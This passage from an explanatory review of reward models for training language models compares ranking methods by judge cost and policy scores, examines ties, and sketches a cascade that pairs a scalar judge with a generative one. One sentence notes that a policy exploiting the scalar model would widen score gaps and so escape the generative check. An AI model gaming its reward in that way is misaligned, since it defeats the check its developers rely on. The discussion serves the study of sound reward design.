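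As the policy improves, its answers begin to rank above the best reference. The system then adds the best new answer to the top of the list, inserts others where many answers fall in the same interval, and drops references that have gone unused for three passes through the data. By the end of training, the average list had grown to seven or eight answers.

| Reward | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Policy's average |
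|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score (DAPO) | 31,000 | 24 million | 53.4 |
| Knockout tournament (ArenaRL) | 101,000 | 155 million | 57.5 |
| All pairs compared (RRC-SCR) | 104,000 | 201 million | 57.7 |
| RankBuffer | 37,000 | 89 million | 57.3 |
| RankBuffer with ties inside intervals | 31,000 | 74 million | 54.3 |

RankBuffer scores within half a point of the best method and uses less than half as many tokens. (The published token total for RRC-SCR is identical to that of a method with twice as many calls, so one of the two totals is probably an error. Another method that compares all pairs used 188 million tokens, which suggests that the RRC-SCR total is about right.) RankBuffer still needs almost four times as many tokens as pointwise scoring, mostly because each call that places a new answer also includes the reference answers. The judge needs the text of those answers, since the policy's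 AlpacaEval score fell from 82.8 to 51.9 when the judge saw only their order.

The last row is the best direct evidence that ties weaken training. The judge and reference answers stay the same, but answers in the same interval share a rank, and the policy's score drops by almost three points.

Both studies use a general language model with ready-made criteria as the judge, so they don't test a reward model that writes its own criteria. They also leave out Bradley-Terry reward models, which take the least compute to rank eight answers, needing only eight passes and no written text. A Bradley-Terry model almost never produces a tie, and a developer worried about outliers could convert its scores into evenly spaced ranks, as RankBuffer does. Neither study measured how accurate this ranking is or how easily the policy could exploit it, so they don't show whether the resulting policy would be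 as good.

A system can also combine the two designs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight or cascaded checks where a system has to judge many answers quickly. In a cascade, a scalar model might score all eight answers and pass only the pairs with close scores to a generative reward model. If five of the 28 pairs were too close to trust, the generative model would write 2,000 tokens instead of 11,200. This works only if the pairs the scalar model gets wrong are mostly ones with close scores. A policy that exploits the scalar model will produce wide score gaps, so the generative model won't check those pairs.

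### What company laboratories have documented

Several of these experiments come from companies that build language models, and they show which tasks the companies are trying generative reward models on. Wang, Liu and colleagues, some of whom are on Alibaba's Qwen Team, trained a policy for difficult prompts and creative writing. Other Alibaba researchers worked on STEP-GRM and MatrixReward, both for general open-ended requests. At Huawei, Yu and colleagues used a generative reward model for questions about images, including maths, counting and reading documents, and used ordinary programs to check as many criteria as possible. Skywork AI, by contrast, used its scalar models to train a chat policy. These experiments don't establish which reward models the companies use for the products they release.
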